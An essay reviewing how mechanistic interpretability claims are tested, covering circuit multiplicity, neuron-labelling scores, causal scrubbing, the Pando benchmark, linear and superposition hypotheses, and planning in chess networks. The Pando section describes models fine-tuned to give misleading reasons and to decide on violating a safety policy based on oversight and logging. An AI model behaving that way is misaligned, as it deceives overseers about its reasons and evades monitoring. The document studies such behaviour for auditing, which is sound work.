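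Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that such tests may not settle the question either. They trained networks on simple logical functions like this one, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activation space.

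The error here is to assume that because one explanation passed the test, no other would. These networks are far simpler than language models, but an exhaustive search is feasible only in networks this small. Researchers who find one working circuit in a large model could easily miss others. That does little harm if all the possible explanations give the same answer to the question someone needs answered, but it matters if they give different answers about, say, which component to remove to stop a dangerous behaviour.

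### Searching until something fits

With so many possible explanations, a researcher who keeps looking will probably find a false one that passes. If each of 20 false explanations has an independent 5% chance of passing a check, at least one passes about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Combining five layers with four ways of measuring an effect gives 20 candidates, though their results would not be fully independent, which usually lowers the 64% figure. If the researcher retests the survivors on fresh data with the same 5% error rate, the chance that any false explanation passes both checks falls to about 5%.

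Testing an explanation on new data protects against a lucky result, but not against a flaw in the method. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on names, objects and sentence templates they had not used to find it, and the direction still had its misleading effect.

### Is it wrong to start with a story?

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used saliency maps and single neurons as case studies to argue that interpretability relied too much on intuition. They called for clear hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For neuron 221, a researcher could have hypothesized that questions about songs activate it more strongly than other sentences in any dataset, then tested this on Wikipedia. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges mechanistic work more favourably by this standard, but still rates its hypotheses as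 only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

Defenders of exploratory work reply that someone has to notice a pattern before anyone can test it. Leavitt and Morcos agree, and they encourage researchers to start from their intuitions. Looking closely at examples also helped expose some of the errors above. Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered theirs by reading sentences. Heap and colleagues had noticed informally that many SAE directions respond to a single token, which led them to a measure that could tell trained networks from random ones. Requiring every study to begin with a fixed hypothesis would have made both discoveries less likely. This is a good reason to explore when looking for an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true.

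## How can an explanation be scored by what it predicts?

Researchers score an explanation by using it to predict a measurement and counting the errors. They can use it to predict when a component is active, what an intervention will do, or how the whole model will behave on new inputs. An explanation that predicts one of these well can still predict the others poorly.

### Predicting when a neuron is active

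The best-known scoring method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and to test the labels. Their method, simulation scoring, has three steps, which The Decoder summarises:

1. GPT-4 reads texts along with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
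2. GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text.
3. The researchers compute the correlation r between the predicted activations s and the real ones a.

r = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) ÷ √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The OpenAI team reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

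A label that is too broad can still get a high score. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In an eight-word text that contains "don't stop" and no other "stop", the label "the word stop" predicts the activations perfectly, so r = 1. If another of the eight words is a "stop" that the feature does not activate on, r falls to about 0.65. The score therefore depends on whether the test texts include cases that the label gets wrong.

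*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that these scores often miss mistakes in an explanation. Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", and one text in a thousand mentions 2001. The chance that any of the five random texts mentions 2001 is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the score will almost always miss the mistake.

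Huang and colleagues looked for such mistakes directly. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had another language model list words that fit the label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the words that fit a label activated its neuron, and 50% of the words that activated a neuron fit its label. For example, the neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday.

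The labels were still much better than randomly assigned ones, which predicted almost nothing. But among these 300 neurons, labels with higher simulation scores did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). All the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes the lack of a positive correlation less surprising.

Some labels are also too vague to test. More than 30% of those from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether a response to "pasta" would count for or against this label. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

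### Predicting what an intervention will do

A label can predict a neuron's activations correctly even if the rest of the network doesn't use them. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether the labels also predict the effects of interventions. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If the network uses a group of neurons to represent the year in the prompt, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

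The researchers ran swaps like this on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked no better than choosing them at random, although labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, so the layer did contain neurons that mattered, but the labels were not a good way to find them. Part of the problem may be that the labels describe individual neurons, since the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

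Features have the same problem, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which the company asks readers to treat as informal notes. One note describes two features that are both active on the word "green" when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" The texts that most strongly activate them look alike, but suppressing one feature changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The researchers then looked at the later features to which each connects most strongly. For the feature with no effect, these were features for hex codes, the strings programmers use to specify colours, so the researchers inferred that it should matter for the question "What is the hex value of green?" When they suppressed it there, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

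One successful example is weak evidence, so they also ran a scored test with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, and the researchers scored the position of the correct feature:

score = (position − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

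A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activate each feature, which are the usual basis for labels. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes lowered the score to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead lowered it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, Claude scored 0.355, which in a group of five places the correct feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 3 by chance. The improvement is modest and the sample is small, but the test was also hard because the researchers had deliberately grouped features that looked alike.

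### Scoring a whole mechanism

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) scores a hypothesis about how several components work together. The hypothesis must specify what each important component computes and which components are irrelevant. It implies that many activations are interchangeable, and the method tests this by swapping them.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. The method works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements at once, choosing the replacement inputs at random. If C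 does affect the answer, these replacements will cause the network to make mistakes.

The result is a percentage based on the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error:

performance kept = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) ÷ (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

For example, if the normal loss is 0.2, the loss after scrubbing is 0.8 and the loss with shuffled labels is 3.2, the hypothesis keeps (3.2 − 0.8) ÷ (3.2 − 0.2), or 80%, of the performance.

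Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. A hypothesis specifying how the network compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets kept 88%. One specifying how it checks their nesting kept 84%, and one specifying both kept 72%. More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they permit more replacements. A hypothesis so vague that it permitted none would keep 100%, so a score means little unless we also know how many replacements the hypothesis permitted.

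The researchers also used the method to test explanations of induction heads. The simple account, in which a previous-token head and an induction head together continue repeated sequences, preserved only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on web text. The researchers then revised the hypothesis so that the induction head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, added further routes for information, and gave three first-layer heads a special role. The revised hypothesis preserved 86%. Because they made these changes to improve the score, the 86% is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the hypothesis in advance.

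The percentage is also easy to misread. In the example with a loss of 0.2, a network that ignored its input and always gave "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each would have a loss of about 0.69, and so would "keep" 84% of the performance. The percentage is this high because shuffling the labels makes a confident network confidently wrong, which sets a very low baseline. A few months after publication, one of the method's authors commented that they had thought they knew how to interpret the numbers but were actually "pretty confused about this".

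Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form "el doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" are equally good labels for the neuron. The label "doctor" would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, while "male" would not imply any bias. Testing which label is correct requires new data that includes female doctors or men who are not doctors.

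Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored it, wrote in a later review that it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. The results helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research. He now thinks researchers should judge methods that use model internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. A commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on very small models, including one where an explanation of how the model does modular arithmetic held up.

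A single percentage also doesn't show how a circuit falls short. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed separate statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, as an ideal circuit would. Of the six published circuits they tested, the Docstring circuit passed the test for unnecessary parts. They could remove 20% of the connections from two others with little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model. These tests show whether researchers have found the right components, but a circuit can pass all three even if the account of what its components compute is wrong, and a different circuit might pass too.

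### Predicting behaviour better than a black-box baseline

People who rely on a model mostly want to know what it will do next. An interpretability tool can appear to help them predict this even when asking the model would have worked as well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark designed to control for it.

The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to follow hidden rules. Each copy reads ten named fields and answers yes or no, and its rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of those fields. In one scenario, the fields describe an AI system's situation, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and the answer is whether to violate a safety policy. They trained a third of the models to give the true reasons for their answers, a third to give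 no reasons, and a third to give confident reasons based on the wrong fields.

The test then runs as follows:

1. GPT-5.1 sees ten random inputs with the model's answers, and in most conditions also the output of one tool on those inputs.
2. It writes down what it thinks the rule is.
3. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to the other 90 inputs.
4. The score is the share of the model's answers that it predicts correctly.

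One black-box baseline uses only the ten examples. Another adds the reasons the model gives when prompted to continue "yes, because" or "no, because". A third uses no language model and takes a majority vote over a sample of decision trees that fit the examples.

Among the internal tools, gradients measure how sensitive the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is to each field. Relevance patching (RelP), a related method, scores each field's contribution to the answer. The logit lens converts activations from intermediate layers into token scores by treating the activations as if they came from the last layer. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the output.

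| Method | No reasons | True reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Vote of decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

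The margins of error are about two percentage points. When the models gave true reasons, asking for those reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool. RelP beat the examples alone by 4.7 points when the models gave no reasons and by 3.7 points when they gave misleading ones. Its lead was about 10 points when GPT-5.1 was given only three examples. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any condition.

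RelP also helped less when the rules were harder. In models that gave no reasons, it raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% for rules with two fields, but only from 57.2% to 60.8% for rules with four. It still helped GPT-5.1 identify the relevant fields in the harder rules, but ten examples were too few to work out how the rules combined them.

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to the fields. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained 2%, while the field's identity explained 47%. RelP thus picked up what affected the model's decision, while the logit lens mostly picked up what the input was about.

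The researchers also derived a limit on how much any tool can help:

0 ≤ best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here, I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer, beyond the new input, the examples and the model's stated reasons. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can raise prediction accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. This limit applies to an ideal predictor. A real predictor can do worse when given more information, as the results for circuit tracing suggest.

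Pando's negative results are fairly convincing. Pando tested 18 variants and reported the best from each family, which favours the tools. It also had an AI agent, Claude Code, run 78 experiments over about 25 hours to find a better method, but the agent improved on RelP by only 1–2 points. However, the models are small and their rules are artificial. The SAEs came from an existing collection, so they may lack directions for rules that fine-tuning added later.

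The positive result for RelP is weaker evidence for interpretability. When the reasons were misleading, the vote of decision trees came within 0.2 points of RelP without access to the model's internals. This baseline relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody would know about an ordinary model. But all the methods had to use random inputs, whereas an auditor who could choose inputs might find out which fields matter by changing one at a time. Gradients and RelP, as used here, provide much the same information. They identify the inputs that affect a decision but do not explain how the network reaches it.

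### Setting the pass mark in advance

None of these scores has an obvious pass mark, so researchers can decide afterwards that 72% is good enough. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to prevent this by fixing four thresholds before the analysis. McCann studied a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets, wrote a specification of its algorithm, and tested the specification on the same network, then on four others trained from different starting points.

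| What the specification had to match | Pass mark | Same network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002–0.00019 |
| Weights (largest squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Effects of ablation (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52–0.69 |

The specification narrowly failed the first test on its own network, and McCann reported the failure without moving the threshold. As McCann acknowledges, it could not have failed the other three. It matched the weights because it consisted of the network's own weights with labels added. For the two tests of interventions, McCann originally planned to predict each effect from a gradient, but these predictions correlated poorly with the real effects, and negatively in three of five networks. McCann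 kept the thresholds but switched to integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along the whole path from one activation to the other. This sum equals the effect of the intervention by a mathematical identity, so an almost perfect correlation was guaranteed.

The other networks were the real test, and the specification failed to predict their weights or the effects of interventions. McCann then proposed that separately trained networks represent the same information in rotated coordinates. Results from nine copies of Pythia-70m, a larger public model, supported this. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations very badly in most layers, but a single rotation restored most of its accuracy.

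McCann calls the thresholds "pre-registered". In medicine and psychology, preregistration usually means that researchers deposit a dated plan with a public registry before they see the data, so that others can check for changes. McCann's project had an earlier position paper, and McCann discloses where the work departed from it, but no outside body enforced the plan. McCann's is the only one of these studies described by its author as preregistered, which suggests that the practice is uncommon in the field, though a handful of papers is too few to show how uncommon. Public benchmarks such as Pando offer some of the same protection, because their creators fix the correct answers and the scoring before anyone else submits a method.

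In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate models. Falsifiable claims would help developers find and correct the cause of a known fault. They argue that steering with SAE features is not yet reliable enough for this, citing a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Reproducible claims would reveal faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Predictive claims would let developers use a model's internals to identify inputs likely to cause trouble, then test the model on them before release. The paper sets no numerical thresholds, so researchers would still have to decide how many of the predicted failures must occur for an explanation to pass.

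## Have the field's general theories survived tests that could refute them?

Most explanations in mechanistic interpretability cover one behaviour in one network, but two hypotheses are more general. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting those directions overlap. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) presents recent evidence as favouring both. But the hypotheses need separate tests, because a network could represent features as directions without storing more features than it has neurons.

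### Othello-GPT and the missing linear code

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Almost every move it predicted was legal.

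The researchers then used probes to look for the board in Othello-GPT's activations. Linear probes misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the network. When the researchers edited the activations so that the nonlinear probes decoded a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board. Othello-GPT therefore used a representation of the board that seemed to be nonlinear.

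The linear representation hypothesis implied that a linear probe should recover the board state from Othello-GPT, but early linear probes did poorly. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, argued that there should be a linear code and found one by labelling discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. The network represents discs relative to the player about to move, which is convenient for predicting moves because both players follow the same rules.

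A strip of three squares shows the difference:

| Square | Disc | Label when black moves | Label when white moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | Mine | Theirs |
| 2 | White | Theirs | Mine |
| 3 | None | Empty | Empty |

Suppose the network stores two numbers along separate directions. The number m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and t is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black if m and t are equal and white if they differ. A linear probe for colour would compute:

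score = w₁m + w₂t + b

A linear probe for colour must give a positive score in both black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a negative score in both white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair of scores adds up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t to recover the colour, and a linear probe for "mine" only has to read m.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later reported that linear probes with the new labels were over 99% accurate in the later layers. Shifting activations along a probe's direction could also change the predicted moves, as if a disc now belonged to the other player.

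The hypothesis predicted only that some linear code would exist, and Nanda chose the labels after the obvious ones had failed. A researcher free to try any labels would probably find some that fit, so the accuracy of the new probes is partly accommodation rather than prediction. But Nanda made one simple change and applied it to every square. The steering experiment is better evidence, because its result played no part in choosing the labels and it could easily have failed. By Lakatos's standard, the revision was progressive. The evidence supports a linear code in one small network trained on one game.

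### Circles and onions

The Othello-GPT result can support only a weaker form of the general theory, since finding one linear code does not rule out nonlinear ones elsewhere. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a strong form, in which linear features make up all of a network's computation, from weaker forms, in which they may be only part of it. If the strong form is true and every feature has a single meaning, a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely.

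The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024), which studied how the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. On a circle, each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, so adding two days means turning two sevenths of the way around. A single line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. The researchers changed the position on the circle inside the models and found that the models used it to compute the answer.

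A linear probe can still read the circle. If the days are evenly spaced at distance 1 from the centre, the readout along the direction towards Monday is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The circle therefore refutes the claim that every feature needs only one direction, but not the claim that features occupy linear parts of the activation space. Allowing features with several dimensions also led to a new prediction, that moving a point around the circle should change the model's arithmetic.

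Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads one token at a time, to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks stored a token's position in the size of its vector instead of its direction. A simplified version with two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), shows how this works. The first token counts fully and the second counts one tenth:

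| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The larger number identifies the first token. Subtracting that token leaves the second, which is why the researchers compared the code to an onion. But no linear probe can read the second token directly. The four activations lie on a straight line along which the second token alternates between A and B, so no single threshold separates the two.

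This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, though only with very small networks. Larger networks on the same task learned linear representations, which suggests that networks use the onion when they have too little room for a linear representation. The weak form survives, but it is much harder to refute. Its defenders can attribute a failed linear probe to the wrong labels, as in Othello-GPT, or allow a feature to have more than one dimension, as with the weekdays. It is now mainly useful as a guide to where researchers should look first.

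### Were sparse autoencoders a confirmed prediction?

Elhage and colleagues, who built the toy models of superposition, wrote that the best way to validate such models was to check their predictions against observations of real networks. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* quotes them and explains one prediction of superposition. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But researchers already knew about these polysemantic neurons and had proposed superposition to explain them.

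Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a newer test. If superposition is real, the sparse, overlapping directions that SAEs find should be easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested this on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A human rater scored how interpretable each unit was, out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median SAE feature scored 12.

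That was a success for the theory, but the prediction was less risky than it seemed in 2023. Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs find readable directions even in transformers with random weights, so readable directions do not prove that training created overlapping features. Results on larger models were also disappointing. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

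### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence, some of which he had helped produce. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that most neurons in large models have one main function and that researchers can therefore study them directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

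His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He concluded that both contain a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

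He also re-examined the circuit originally used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into dog neurons. He now thinks no later part of the network uses that combination to recover the car feature. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect more related things during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the things it detects were unrelated.

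The retraining experiments test this idea against superposition more directly than relabelling an existing neuron does. Cammarata improved InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mix unrelated features. He instead found neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. These results could have contradicted his idea, although they depend on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

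For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and he treats these two ends, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. The remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing".

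### Is 90% an improvement on 1.7%?

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure from 2023, when the OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models and different measures:

| Model | Year | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
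| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

The middle row, which Hindustan Times reports, is the closest to a fair comparison because it uses the same model as in 2023, but the measure changed. The older measure depended on how well the tools of the time could explain a neuron, so a neuron with a single clear meaning could still fail. The rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects both better tools and a different criterion, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

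Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports. He objected that Cammarata's criterion for a single meaning was too loose and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic. The objection is serious because people are good at finding something that a set of examples has in common. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons.

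A better check is whether a neuron's description predicts anything further. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, lists three ways the case for neurons could have failed. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might respond to inputs too varied for a short description, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict their activations.

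The researchers tested each possibility on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run increased the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' influence comes from a small share of strong activations. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A language model given only a neuron's description could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy, but this test is easy because random texts rarely come close to matching the description. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore.

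The researchers also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is their most convincing result, because a description that only summarised existing examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Other groups reached compatible results. Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, then looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on prompts that look unrelated, some about the password-cracking program John the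 Ripper and others about the writer of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This should make neurons easier to interpret in context, but it is weak evidence against superposition. In the toy models, features can share neurons because they are rarely active together, so simultaneous use should be rare under superposition too.

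Even if neurons were readable, the rest of the network would still have superposition. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions at each position. If most of those neurons do different jobs, their output directions must overlap, because at most 5,120 directions can be at right angles to one another in that space. Cammarata's evidence therefore challenges the idea that neurons are arbitrary mixtures more than the idea that networks represent many features in a small space.

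### Would readable neurons make alignment a normal science?

One admirer of the essay, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, drew a larger conclusion from it, writing that researchers could start making alignment, the effort to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend, into a "normal science". Cammarata uses the phrase for direct experiments on neurons and circuits, many of them run by AI agents. He also hopes, more speculatively, that each neuron researchers understand will narrow the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, and so make progress easier. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

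Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding neurons one by one does not guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might combine with one for socks as part of a plan to take over the world, and researchers could not discover the plan from either label. A catalogue of neurons would be a good starting point for finding such combinations, but researchers would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Kuhn's normal science also begins only once researchers agree on their basic concepts, and in this dispute they disagree about what counts as one meaning.

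### A correct prediction from individual neurons

Researchers had used individual neurons to make a successful prediction well before the essay. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the image model CLIP that respond to both pictures and words. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. If a word and an object activate the same neuron, writing the word on something else might make CLIP misclassify it as the object. When the researchers attached a handwritten label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP's probability for "iPod" rose from 0.4% to 99.7%.

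According to the paper, the discovery of the neurons led to the test. That makes the error a novel prediction, although outsiders cannot check that the discovery came first. The prediction was not very risky, because OpenAI had already reported that CLIP could read text in images. Someone who knew this might have guessed that labels would mislead it.

Another of the paper's experiments depended more on a particular neuron, which Goh and colleagues had found responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When they covered a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Someone who knew only that CLIP can read would not have predicted that mistake, so it is better evidence that the researchers had understood the neuron.

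## Did interpretability discover that trained networks plan ahead?

A language model produces text one token at a time, and some chess networks choose a move in a single pass. Neither procedure requires planning, so researchers have looked inside several networks to see whether they plan anyway.

In this research, planning means that a network represents a future step before reaching it and uses that representation to choose the steps before it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, divide planning into forward planning, in which the model forms a representation of a later word, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words that lead to the later one. For example, a model that answers a question with "an elephant" must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If a representation of "elephant" makes it choose "an", it has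 planned one word ahead.

A probe may find information about a future step in a network, but that information counts as a plan only if the network uses it. Researchers have to test this with an intervention. The definition is still modest, because it does not require the network to compare several options, as a person does when choosing between two chess moves.

### Future moves in games

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the paper examines only the network that proposes moves, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. Othello-GPT represents the current board, and the paper tests whether Leela's network also represents future moves.

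The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6 and a black pawn takes it. The sacrifice is good only because of the third move, in which White's rook delivers checkmate on h4.

To test whether Leela relies on the third move, the researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. They chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's, so that the difference would probably involve tactics and not simple rules of thumb. They measured the effect in log odds:

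log odds = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced Leela's log odds for the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often moves information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

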